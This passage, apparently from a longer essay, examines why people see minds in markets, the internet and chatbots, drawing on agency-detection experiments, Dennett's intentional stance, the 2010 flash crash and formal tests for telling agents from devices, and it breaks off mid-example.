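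The evolutionary reasoning is easy to state. Suppose there is a rustle in the grass, and p is the probability that a predator made it. Running away is worthwhile on average if

p × (cost of ignoring a predator) > (1 − p) × (cost of running from nothing)

If ignoring a predator does a thousand times as much harm as running needlessly, an animal should run whenever the probability p that a predator is there is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. This rule is right even though an animal that follows it will flee from hundreds of harmless noises for every real predator.

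But the calculation applies to actions rather than beliefs. A homeowner buys fire insurance without expecting a fire, and an animal could likewise run from a rustle that was almost certainly the wind. Willard and Russell-Wilks add that an animal in danger should be fleeing, not working out what the predator thinks and wants. So even if evolution did favour jumpiness, it need not have favoured a belief in hidden minds.

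The theory has also done poorly in experiments. If the device exists to protect us, people should detect more imaginary agents when they feel threatened. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, found no such effect in five studies. Two other research projects did find one. In all of these experiments, though, the threat had little to do with the agents participants were looking for. For example, people might see frightening material and then do an unrelated detection task.

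Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) designed a better test in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*. Participants explored a dark, foggy forest in virtual reality for five minutes and pressed a button whenever they thought they had detected a being. The forest contained no beings, but one group had been told to expect hostile ones and the other to expect the same number of neutral ones. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and had 199 usable participants.

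The group that expected hostile beings was more anxious, as intended. Its members reported 4.89 beings on average, against 3.08 in the other group, but individuals varied widely, and one person pressed the button 61 times. The p-value was .060, just above the conventional limit of .05, so the study did not confirm the prediction. A second test, designed to show that any effect was too small to matter, also failed, so the study did not refute the prediction either. More anxious people did report somewhat more beings. Willard and Russell-Wilks write that almost 30 years have produced "no supportive empirical evidence". They have a good case, but this overstates it, because the evidence is mixed and rather weak.

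A rival theory does better. Andersen (2019), in *Predictive coding in agency detection*, argues that people have no special device for detecting agents. The brain combines what it expects with what it senses, and it relies more on expectation when the senses are unreliable. This is the likelihood ratio again. In fog, a dark shape is nearly as probable if it is a tree as if it is a person, so the ratio might be 1.2. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance of meeting a person at that spot should now think it 55 percent likely. Someone who started at 5 percent should go up only to about 6. In clear daylight the shape would obviously be a tree, and both would conclude that nobody was there. (The numbers are invented.)

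The theory therefore predicts that people should make more false detections when they expect agents and when their surroundings are hard to perceive. Andersen, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Agency detection in predictive minds*, using a virtual forest that also contained no agents. Szymanek and colleagues report that the study's participants detected more agents when they had been led to expect more, and when the environment was harder to see and hear.

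If the same holds outside the laboratory, a person who has read that the internet is waking up will be quicker to see an unexplained glitch as a sign of it. Kelly's stray packets, the few malformed ones whose origin nobody could trace, were ambiguous enough that readers could see in them what they expected to see.

### Why large systems invite this response

Neither the hyperactive device nor the fog explains much about markets, because people don't think they have seen or heard a market. Willard and Russell-Wilks make the same point about gods, many of which have no body that anyone could detect, so the thing to explain is why people attribute thoughts and desires to them. On their account, people do this slowly and deliberately, when something is important to them and they have no simpler causal explanation for it.

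Their main example is the weather. A storm is important and hard to predict. Attributing it to an angry being gives people an explanation and some sense of control, because they can try to keep that being happy. Another example comes from the anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, who worked among the Azande of central Africa. When a granary collapsed on some people, the Azande knew that termites had weakened it, but they attributed the accident to witchcraft because termites did not explain why it fell at that moment, on those people.

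Markets, the internet and technology as a whole have the features that seem to bring this on. What follows is an inference, since these experiments used alarm clocks, robots and dark forests and not stock exchanges. To begin with, such systems are unpredictable even to specialists, and the unpredictable gadgets and the coin-tossing robot seemed more mindlike than the others. They also have no visible controller. If a shop raises its prices, a customer can blame the owner, but when bread goes up everywhere there is no one to blame. In an experiment that Waytz and colleagues describe, people who had no control over some moving marbles used more words implying intention than people who could control them. (This may only mean that they talked more.)

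Finally, these systems affect people's jobs, savings and friendships. People saw more of a mind in a robot when they could win a few dollars by predicting what it would do, and a pension is a much larger stake. Waytz and colleagues also cite experiments in which people were more inclined to blame an intentional agent for events that were bad or unexpected. A market crash is both bad and unexpected, and an investor who knows that rising interest rates caused it may still wonder why it came the week after she bought shares. The Azande asked the same question about the granary. Ordinary language also makes it easier to see intentions in markets. News reports say that the market shrugged off bad news or punished a company, and experiments suggest that such wording can change what readers expect prices to do next.

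If this account is right, people should stop seeing minds in a system once they have a better explanation of it. Willard and Russell-Wilks give the decline of rainmaking rituals in China as an example. People abandoned the rituals because a new explanation of rain made them seem pointless, not because someone had shown that they failed. Similarly, the congested Berkeley internet connection may have seemed stubborn to its users, but Van Jacobson had no reason to see it that way once he had found the cause.

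However, this remedy works slowly with a complex system, because knowing how the parts work does not fully explain how the whole behaves. An engineer can explain every router and still be unable to say why traffic surged on a particular afternoon. An economist can explain why a trader sold, but not why the market fell by 3 percent instead of 1. People tend to attribute this unexplained behavior to a mind.

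### Companies and chatbots

Companies are an intermediate case because they are made of people and have official goals. In *Intuitions about Consciousness* (2008), the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz asked people how natural various sentences about a corporation sounded. Participants were comfortable with sentences saying that a corporation wants, intends or believes something, but found it odd to say that one is feeling great joy. Later work by Adam Arico suggested that sentences about a corporation's feelings sound less odd with more context, so part of the contrast may come from the wording. Still, ordinary speakers do seem to distinguish between having goals and having experiences. Someone who says that the market wants lower interest rates is probably not claiming that it feels anything.

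In a 2014 paper on mental states and group agents, Adrianna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and colleagues found that people sometimes attribute a belief or desire to a group without attributing it to any of its members. So "the company wants" isn't always shorthand for what its managers want. The researchers also scanned participants' brains while the participants read about the mental states of individuals and groups, or predicted what those individuals and groups would do. The brain areas people use for thinking about minds were about as active for groups as for individuals. This suggests that people understand firms in much the same way as they understand persons, but it doesn't establish whether firms really have beliefs beyond those of their staff.

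Unlike alarm clocks, chatbots are trained on human writing and answer in fluent sentences that contain the word "I", so they readily bring to mind what people know about humans. When Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed 300 American adults about ChatGPT for a 2024 paper, about two thirds thought it might have some degree of conscious experience. Those who used it more often were more inclined to think so. If familiarity always reduced anthropomorphism, one would expect the opposite trend, although using a chatbot teaches people little about how it works. People who already saw a mind in ChatGPT may also have liked using it more.

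Like the cardboard triangles, a chatbot may seem to have a mind partly because of choices its makers have made. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues tested several leading language models for humanlike behaviour, such as expressing empathy or claiming a personal history. Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges, so a test with a single question would have missed them. An experiment with 1,101 people confirmed that models that behaved in these ways seemed more human to their users.

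The wish for company also influences how people see machines. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social lives. But people with a stronger desire for social connection saw more human qualities in it, and people who saw more human qualities in it reported that it affected their relationships more. These last two findings are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between the two groups.

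None of this settles what chatbots are like. A user who has seen a chatbot solve problems during a long conversation may have good grounds to conclude that it can solve them. But if she also concludes that it enjoys her company, she is relying on friendly words that it would probably produce whether or not it enjoyed anything.

### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Psychologists can explain why people see minds in networks, but that doesn't prove that networks have no minds. Judging a belief false because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are poor evidence about molecules, but he was right about the structure. People also use their knowledge of themselves to understand one another, and they are right that other people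 have minds.

We can use the psychology to estimate how strongly the impression of life counts as evidence. In Heider and Simmel's first group, 33 of 34 viewers (97 percent) saw living beings in a film that showed only cardboard. If everyone would have seen living beings in a film of real ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, so the impression is almost no evidence that something is alive.

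But that figure applies only to things that someone has made to look alive. People rarely see intentions in a falling rock or a pile of sand, so when they see them in something that nobody designed for effect, such as an unfamiliar animal, the impression is much stronger evidence. For the internet, the strength of that evidence depends largely on which part gave the impression. An app that its makers have tuned to hold our attention is like the film. Routers passing packets to one another weren't designed for effect, but very few people ever watch them, and the usual impression of a living internet comes from elsewhere.

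A ratio close to 1 also doesn't count against a belief. Kelly and Heylighen offered arguments as well as impressions, and a theory about why the idea appeals to them does not rebut those arguments.

The same psychology can also make people overlook minds. Waytz and colleagues suggest that we attribute less of a mind to people whose behaviour seems routine, or whom we don't expect to deal with, because we have little need to predict them. Cruelty towards strangers often involves this failure to recognise a mind. If a worldwide network did have aims, and pursued them through small changes over decades, it would do none of the chasing and hiding that made the triangles so easy to read. We might well not sense a mind when we looked at it, but that would be weak evidence that it didn't have one.

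## When does treating a system as an agent help prediction, and when does it mislead?

We can predict people's behavior well by treating them as agents with beliefs and desires. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an example in *True Believers* (1981). We overhear a woman on the phone telling her husband that he can bring his boss to dinner and should buy some wine on the way. We can then predict that within an hour or so a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Someone who tracked every particle in the town could predict the same thing, but only with an enormous amount of work. Treating machines and even markets as agents sometimes helps too, but it can also distort people's expectations.

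### A stone, a thermostat and a chess program

Dennett describes three strategies, or stances, for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the thing's composition and the laws of physics. For example, we can calculate that a stone dropped from a 20-metre tower will hit the ground after about two seconds. We couldn't work out that time from knowing where the stone "wants" to be, even if Aristotle were right that stones fall because they belong at the centre of the world.

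In the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do. We can predict that a thermostat set to 19 degrees will turn the heating on when the room gets colder than that, without knowing whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip. The prediction fails if the thermostat is broken or miswired, and then we have to look at the wiring.

In the *intentional stance*, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act accordingly. For example, we can predict that a chess program won't take your knight if it would lose a rook three moves later as a result. Few of its opponents could predict this from its code. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, and Dennett estimates that perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. So even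 when we can't guess the exact move, we can rule out more than 80 percent of the legal moves.

We can take the intentional stance towards almost anything, treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. This was a useful way to explain how to protect a water pump. We could also say that the lectern in a lecture hall believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This always correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but as Dennett points out, we already knew that and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

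### What a goal has to add

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical mechanism covers all of this behaviour and nothing else. Saying the animal wants food therefore connects facts that would otherwise look unrelated. A thermostat closes its switch the same way every time, so describing the mechanism already covers everything we could explain by saying it wants the room at 19 degrees.

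Ten years after *True Believers*, Dennett proposed a more exact standard in *Real Patterns* (1991). He starts with a picture made of 900 dots in ten rows. Along each row, runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones, forming five black bars. Sending the picture by listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule and then listing the dots that break it usually takes fewer. Naming one dot takes about 10 bits, since 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 dots, so a picture with 9 wrong dots takes about 90 bits plus a few for the rule.

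The saving shrinks as the errors increase. If a share p of the dots are wrong, and the errors fall at random, even the best code needs about

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits per dot. With a quarter of the dots wrong, this comes to 0.81 bits per dot, or about 730 for the picture. With half of them wrong it comes to 1 bit per dot, so the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list of dots, whether or not anyone has found that description.

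He applies the same standard to goals, using the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Mathematicians have proved that some arrangements of cells could work as a general-purpose computer, so a large enough one could play chess. Someone who knew only the rule would have to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps to predict the next move, while someone who recognised a chess player could predict it by looking for a good move.

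The second person would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but would do vastly less work. When Dennett says that talk of goals describes a real pattern, he means that it lets us predict a lot from very little. The example also shows that a system can run on fixed rules and still be an agent. Every cell in the grid obeys one simple rule, yet the most useful description of the whole is that it is trying to win. So pointing out that routers follow instructions doesn't settle whether the internet is an agent.

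### Is agency only a matter of convenience?

This standard may seem to make agency depend on the observer. A child might predict a thermostat's behaviour better by supposing that it wants the room warm, while an engineer doesn't need that assumption. It would be odd if the thermostat were an agent for the child but not for the engineer. Dennett invited this objection by writing that we can decide on pragmatic grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking if it really has beliefs. Stephen Stich quotes and criticises this view in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011).

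The philosopher John Searle thinks Dennett misses the difference between having a mind and merely seeming to. Philosophers call the way a thought is about something *intentionality*. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle holds that the intentionality of minds is intrinsic, and that words have meaning only because of it. He argues that much of what we say about machines describes them only as if they had intentionality. Murphy (2014) quotes some of his examples, including a thermostat that "perceives" changes in temperature and a carburettor that "knows" when to enrich the mixture. Nanay (2006) describes a version of the argument for computers, in which a program's states are about something only because of the programmer.

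Dennett replies that we are free to take the intentional stance towards anything, but whether it works is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who can calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street and so never need to think about beliefs. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move as he dials. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements or words and had the same effect on the market. Dennett argues that the Martians miss something real if they don't see what all these ways of placing the order have in common.

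He also denies that human thoughts have a special kind of intentionality. A drinks machine that accepts American quarters will also accept Panamanian quarter-balboas, because the coins have the same size, weight and metal. In the United States, accepting a quarter-balboa is an error. If a Panamanian firm buys the machine to collect quarter-balboas, accepting a quarter becomes the error, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks our thoughts get their meaning in a similar way, with natural selection in place of the owner. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that he fails to establish this for thoughts.

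Dennett has a good answer to the objection that treating a system as an agent is merely convenient, which is that the treatment has to predict what the system does. Anyone can adopt astrology too, but he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on its patterns, only by selling them. It is less clear that a system has beliefs just because we can predict it this way. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say in an hour's conversation. We could predict its answers by treating it as an intelligent person, although it only looks them up. The list would be far too long to build, and Dennett could say that any real system this predictable must have a rich internal organisation, but then the organisation seems to matter as well as the predictions.

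Dennett also accepts that the stance can leave some questions without an answer. Two people might interpret the same woman's beliefs differently and disagree about what she will do in some important case, yet predict her behavior equally well over the years. He thinks there might then be no further fact about who was right. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far this account is committed to realism and proposes a stricter criterion, under which a system has a pattern only if a short program can translate its physical states into that pattern. This would exclude an interpretation that someone has to make up afresh at every step, as we did with the lectern.

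We don't have to settle much of this dispute for a market or a network until we know whether describing it as wanting things helps us predict it. Searle would say that even a successful prediction doesn't show that a market really wants anything. But if the description doesn't improve our predictions, Dennett has no reason to accept it either.

### What the market expects and what it wants

Treating a system as an agent sometimes improves predictions. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay out according to the interest rate set by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, so the prices show roughly what rate they expect. In a 2001 paper, the economist Kenneth Kuttner used these prices to split each change in the rate into an expected part and a surprise. Bond yields responded strongly to the surprises and hardly at all to the expected changes. We can therefore learn a good deal about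 how yields will respond from whether "the market expected" a change, which we can estimate from a single price without modeling thousands of traders.

By Dennett's standard, the market's "expectation" looks like a real pattern, but an expectation is not a goal. People who say that the market wants lower interest rates usually mean that share prices would rise if rates fell. That prediction is reasonable, but it follows from how investors value shares, and attributing a desire to the market adds no information.

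Morris, Sheldon and colleagues (2006), in *Metaphors and the market*, tested whether describing a share index as an agent affects people's predictions. Students at Cornell University looked at how the Nasdaq index had moved on each of six days, three rising and three falling, and read a commentator's description of each day. For some students, the descriptions presented the movement as an agent's action, as in "the Nasdaq climbed higher". For others, they presented it as the motion of an object, as when an index drops off a cliff, or used no metaphor. Some students saw the prices in a graph, and others saw the same prices in a table. They then rated where the index would close the next day, from 1 (much lower) to 7 (much higher), with 4 meaning no change.

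| Prices shown as | Wording | Rating after rising days | Rating after falling days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | Agent | 4.73 | 3.22 | 1.51 |
| Graph | Object | 4.28 | 3.73 | 0.55 |
| Graph | Plain | 4.37 | 3.95 | 0.42 |
| Table | Agent | 4.71 | 3.64 | 1.07 |
| Table | Object | 4.35 | 3.60 | 0.75 |
| Table | Plain | 4.53 | 3.60 | 0.93 |

The larger the difference, the more strongly students expected the trend to continue. Share indices move almost at random from one day to the next, so the difference should have been close to zero. With a graph, the difference was about three times as large after agent wording as after other kinds of wording. This makes sense if the students were taking the intentional stance. Someone who has been walking towards the station for ten minutes will probably keep going because she wants to catch her train, but an index has no goal that would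 keep it rising.

With a table of numbers, the effect of agent wording was too small to be statistically significant. Morris and colleagues had predicted this, because they thought a line on a graph looks more like something moving. But an effect that is significant in one condition and not in the other may still be about the same size in both. When the researchers directly compared the effect of wording in the two formats, they found a reliable difference for only one of three questions, which asked what other listeners would guess, and not for the question about students' own expectations.

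The effects were also modest. Wording accounted for 4.3 percent of the variation in students' own expectations, 4.5 percent in what they thought other listeners would guess, and 13.4 percent in what they thought the commentator expected. These percentages are partial eta-squared values, which exclude variation explained by the other factors.

This pattern suggests that the students may simply have taken "climbed" as a sign that the commentator was confident, and trusted him. When Morris and colleagues controlled statistically for what students thought the commentator expected, the wording no longer had a significant effect on the students' own expectations. The researchers reply that trust in the commentator would have had the same effect with a table. That is a fair argument, but it depends on the difference between the formats, which was the least reliable result.

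The paper also reports 64 participants, but its F-tests, which compare the effect of the wording with the variation among people, have 104 degrees of freedom. With 64 people in four groups there should be 60, and 104 would require 108 people. Either the number of participants or the tests must be wrong, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

The paper's other studies are about when people use agent wording. Morris and colleagues collected 1,454 descriptions of the three main American share indices from *Business Center*, a programme on the financial channel CNBC, between January and June 2000. Coders classed 569 as agent metaphors, 433 as object metaphors and 452 as plain. The more an index had risen that day, the larger the share of agent metaphors (a correlation of 0.27) and the smaller the share of object metaphors (−0.33). A second sample of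 774 descriptions, from a period after the market had fallen, showed the same tendency.

To test whether commentators are just happier to give the market credit for good news, Morris and colleagues asked 70 Stanford students to describe graphs aloud. They told some students that the graphs showed the Nasdaq, which the students would want to rise because local jobs depended on it, and others that the graphs showed an index of energy shortages, which they would want to fall. Both groups used more agent-like language for rising lines than for falling ones. The researchers think this is because animals can climb and most objects can only fall.

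If people describe a share index as an agent more often when it rises, we can learn little about the market from their choice of words, because a rise doesn't make the index more of an agent.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices had already fallen because of worries about Greek debt. Shortly after 2:40 p.m., the main indices fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. Shares in some large companies briefly traded for a penny. An observer could easily describe this as the market panicking and then coming to its senses.

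That September, the two American agencies that regulate these markets published a report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. It traces much of the fall to an investment fund that wanted to protect itself against falling prices. At 2:32, the fund started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. E-Minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

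High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts at first. Their programs avoid holding much for long, so they soon began selling as well, often to one another. In 14 seconds, they traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. This trading added a lot to the volume, though hardly anyone was buying to keep, and the fund's program responded to the volume by selling faster. Suppose that traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute. The program would then sell 900. If they pass the same contracts back and forth until the total reaches 20,000, it would sell 1,800, even though there is no extra demand. (These totals are invented.)

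At 2:45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in E-Minis for five seconds. Prices steadied, then began to rise. The trading rules explain why such a short pause would help, which "the market panicked" does not: a pause interrupts the loop and gives buyers time to return. The rules also help explain why the fund had earlier sold as many contracts without a crash. That time it used people as well as programs that took account of price and time, and the sale took more than five hours.

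The intentional stance still works for some of the participants. The fund wanted protection, and the trading firms wanted to avoid losses. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London who had placed large orders on the day of the crash that he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Experts disagree about how much he contributed to the crash, but a full account needs to include his intentions, and the official report hadn't mentioned him. None of these people wanted share prices to collapse and recover within half an hour. The collapse resulted from what they and their programs did together, and explaining it as something the market wanted would have made the cause harder to find.

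### Seeing too little

Refusing to see an agent can also be a mistake, and comparative psychologists have argued about this for more than a century. In 1894 the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed what is now called *Morgan's canon*, the rule that we should never explain an animal's action by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. His fox terrier, Tony, could open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him learn. Tony used to push his head through the railings until one day he happened to lift the latch, and it took many repetitions before he went straight to the right place. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

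The case of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, vindicated the canon. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that when Hans had to tap out numbers written on cards, he was right 98 percent of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8 percent of the time if the questioner didn't. Hans was watching for tiny movements that people made when he reached the answer. People were right to see him as an agent, since he looked for cues and got food for using them well, but they had misjudged what he could do.

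The primatologist Frans de Waal thought many scientists had become too cautious about attributing mental traits to animals. He coined the word *anthropodenial* for rejecting in advance the idea that humans and other animals share such traits. When two chimpanzees kiss after a fight, for example, a cautious scientist may write of "mouth-to-mouth contact". De Waal argued that if humans and chimpanzees behave alike in similar circumstances, the causes are probably alike too, because the two species share an ancestor that lived only several million years ago. Assuming different causes is less simple, because the same behaviour would have had to evolve twice.

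Sceptics have often been wrong about particular abilities. In the 1790s the Italian naturalist Lazzaro Spallanzani found that bats could avoid obstacles when blinded but not when their ears were blocked. Most naturalists still believed that bats navigated by touch, until Donald Griffin and his colleagues detected their ultrasonic calls in the late 1930s. Anthropologists used to define humans as the animal that makes tools, but in 1960 Jane Goodall saw chimpanzees in Tanzania strip the leaves off twigs and fish for termites with them.

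Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson's 1998 experiment with scrub jays is the best model for testing claims about what a system knows, because it inferred what the birds knew from where they searched. The jays hid peanuts and wax worms in trays of sand. They prefer fresh worms to peanuts, but worms rot. Jays that had learned this searched for worms four hours after hiding them, but for peanuts when the worms had been there for five days. Other jays had always found fresh worms, because the researchers replaced the old ones, and these birds still searched for worms after five days. The researchers removed all the food before the test, so smell can't explain the choices.

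This is how an agent should behave, since what the jays did depended on what they had learned their actions would achieve. One could describe the same behaviour with fixed rules, but the rules would have to mention the kind of food, the place, the time and each bird's experience. "It wants a fresh worm and remembers when it hid them" is shorter and covers more cases. So Morgan's canon and Dennett's standard can lead to different descriptions. The canon favours the lower ability, even when a description that uses the higher one is simpler and predicts more. Morgan later added that his rule doesn't exclude higher abilities if there is independent evidence that the animal has them.

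De Waal's argument from ancestry doesn't support the claim that the internet has goals, because the internet and humans have no common ancestor from which both could have inherited goals. But people have wrongly denied that animals have certain abilities, which gives sceptics a reason to check their tests. For years, elephants had seemed unable to use sticks to reach food. An elephant smells and feels with its trunk, so picking up a stick gets in the way of finding the food. In a 2011 study, researchers at the National Zoo in Washington instead gave a seven-year-old elephant called Kandula a sturdy plastic cube. He rolled it under fruit that hung out of reach and stood on it to get the fruit.

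## Can a formal test tell an agent from a device?

Dennett's standard is to treat a system as an agent if doing so helps predict what it does, but he gave no way to calculate how much it helps. Several researchers have since proposed formal tests. The tests mostly give the same results for people and stones but not for thermostats, and much of the internet is more like a thermostat than a person.

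### A triangle among balloons

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes the most direct calculation. An observer watches a system take an input and give an output at each step, and considers two families of explanation for its behavior. Device explanations are rules that go straight from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". Agent explanations assign the system a goal and assume that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal.

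The observer gives each rule and each goal a weight in advance, and uses the weights to average the probabilities within each family:

P(behaviour | device) = sum over rules of weight × P(behaviour | rule)

P(behaviour | agent) = sum over goals of weight × P(behaviour | goal)

If the two families start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

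Because of the averaging, a family doesn't score higher just by containing a rule for every behaviour. The more behaviours it allows for, the less probability it can give to each.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world, where a triangle moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move can depend only on what is in the cell ahead and on its previous move. Six kinds of cell and four previous moves make 24 situations, which allow 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible rules. The agent family has only four goals, one for each balloon.

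A made-up path shows how the calculation works. If the triangle has been in a situation n times and always made the same move, the device family gives those moves a probability of

6 / [(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)]

This probability is 1/4 for one visit, 1/20 for three and 1/56 for five. Suppose the triangle is already heading right along an L-shaped corridor with a balloon at the far end. It makes five moves to the right, turns up at a wall, makes three more moves up across open floor, and then moves up into the balloon. These are four different situations, so the device family gives the path a probability of 1/56 × 1/4 × 1/20 × 1/4 = 1/17,920.

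For an agent that makes the best move T times out of T, the probability is 1/(T + 1), because the observer doesn't know beforehand how often the agent makes mistakes. With ten moves and four equally likely goals, this gives 1/11 × 1/4 = 1/44. The path favours the agent by 17,920 to 44, or about 407 to 1. The observer has to learn a separate response for each situation to describe a device, but only has to identify one goal to describe an agent.

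Orseau and colleagues report the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| What the triangle does | Score as device | Score as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon that is 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Follows the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |
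| Changes goal on the way | 64.49 | 92.14 with a fixed goal, 30.30 if goals can change |

A difference of x between two scores means a likelihood ratio of e^x. For the straight path, the difference is 6.85, so the odds are about 940 to 1 that the triangle is an agent. For circling, they are about 290 million to 1 that it is a device. The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary still counts as an agent, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. (For the wall-following path, the paper gives 17.24 for a figure that should match the difference of 25.46, so there is an error somewhere, but both numbers strongly favour the device.)

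The random path shows that the test can favor a description that fits poorly. The test gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, but giving all four moves an equal chance at every step would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either family. The test favors the device only because the agent description fits slightly worse.

### How much depends on the observer

In the most revealing path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals should favour the device by about a trillion to one. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the odds for the same path were about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent.

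Observers can push the result in the direction they prefer if they extend only the agent family or only the device family after seeing the behaviour. For example, they might let agents change their minds, which is reasonable because people do, but not improve the device family by giving devices a longer memory.

Including every possible rule doesn't solve this. Suppose we allow all computer programs as devices and halve a program's weight for each extra bit of length. One fairly short program can take any goal and work out the best action, so every agent can also be described as a device using a small number of extra bits. However long we watch, the device family will never fall behind by more than that number of bits. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But they don't penalise the time their agents spend planning, so almost anything might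 now look like an agent. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. We can't work out how large these penalties should be by observing the system.

Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. The result is still useful because two observers who disagree can find out which of their assumptions causes the disagreement. They may also find that their different assumptions don't affect the answer, as with the circling triangle, where only extreme assumptions would change it.

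### Every fixed behaviour suits some goal

An observer who puts no limits on goals and beliefs can interpret even a simple device as an agent. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat a goal as an event that the system tries to bring about at least once. They show that any deterministic behaviour, meaning one that always responds to the same history in the same way, is the uniquely best behaviour for some combination of goal and beliefs. The observer can suppose that the system believes any other behaviour would make success impossible. For example, the observer could interpret a lamp that blinks once a second as an agent that believes any other rhythm would prevent it from achieving its goal.

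This proves formally the problem that Dennett illustrated with the lectern. The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the system would respond to every possible input, so watching it for longer wouldn't help. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to tests like the one with the balloons. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiments by allowing only four goals and assuming that the agent knows the maze. More generally, it can help to give less weight to goals with longer descriptions. A goal that has to list every action is as long as a description of the behaviour itself, so an observer who weights goals this way gains nothing by attributing it to the system.

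Even when the goal is sensible, an agent's beliefs can be hard to infer from its actions. McGregor and colleagues imagine a system that has a 90 percent chance of succeeding on its first step. It then enters situation X if it succeeded and situation Y if it failed, but it can't tell which. Action A succeeds in X, and action B succeeds in Y. If the system needs to succeed only once, it should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. An observer who didn't know this might wrongly conclude that the system believes it is in Y.

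Another approach is to look inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently translate a machine's internal states into beliefs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which one has to act without seeing everything relevant.) Their definition requires that the machine's beliefs change according to Bayes' rule when it receives an input, and that its output always be the best action given its beliefs and its goal.

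Suppose a machine stores a whole number n, which we interpret as a belief that the odds are 2^n to 1 that line A is more reliable than line B. If the machine receives a signal that is twice as probable when A is more reliable than when B is, Bayes' rule doubles the odds, so n should rise by one. If n instead jumps from 3 to 7, this interpretation is wrong, though another might still work.

This is more demanding than finding a goal that fits the behaviour, but the beliefs need not be true, or even be about the machine's real surroundings. Biehl and Virgo note that a machine with no outputs at all can be interpreted as influencing the world. Their definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, which would exclude most people. To apply it, someone must already have decided where the machine ends and its surroundings begin, which is one of the main disputes about the internet.

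### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does not, because it would do nothing differently if the pipe were wider. The paper argues that looking at what a system actually does isn't enough to identify an agent, since the rock stops the water as well as if it were trying to.

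They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with a probability of 0.75 and slips to the other side with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

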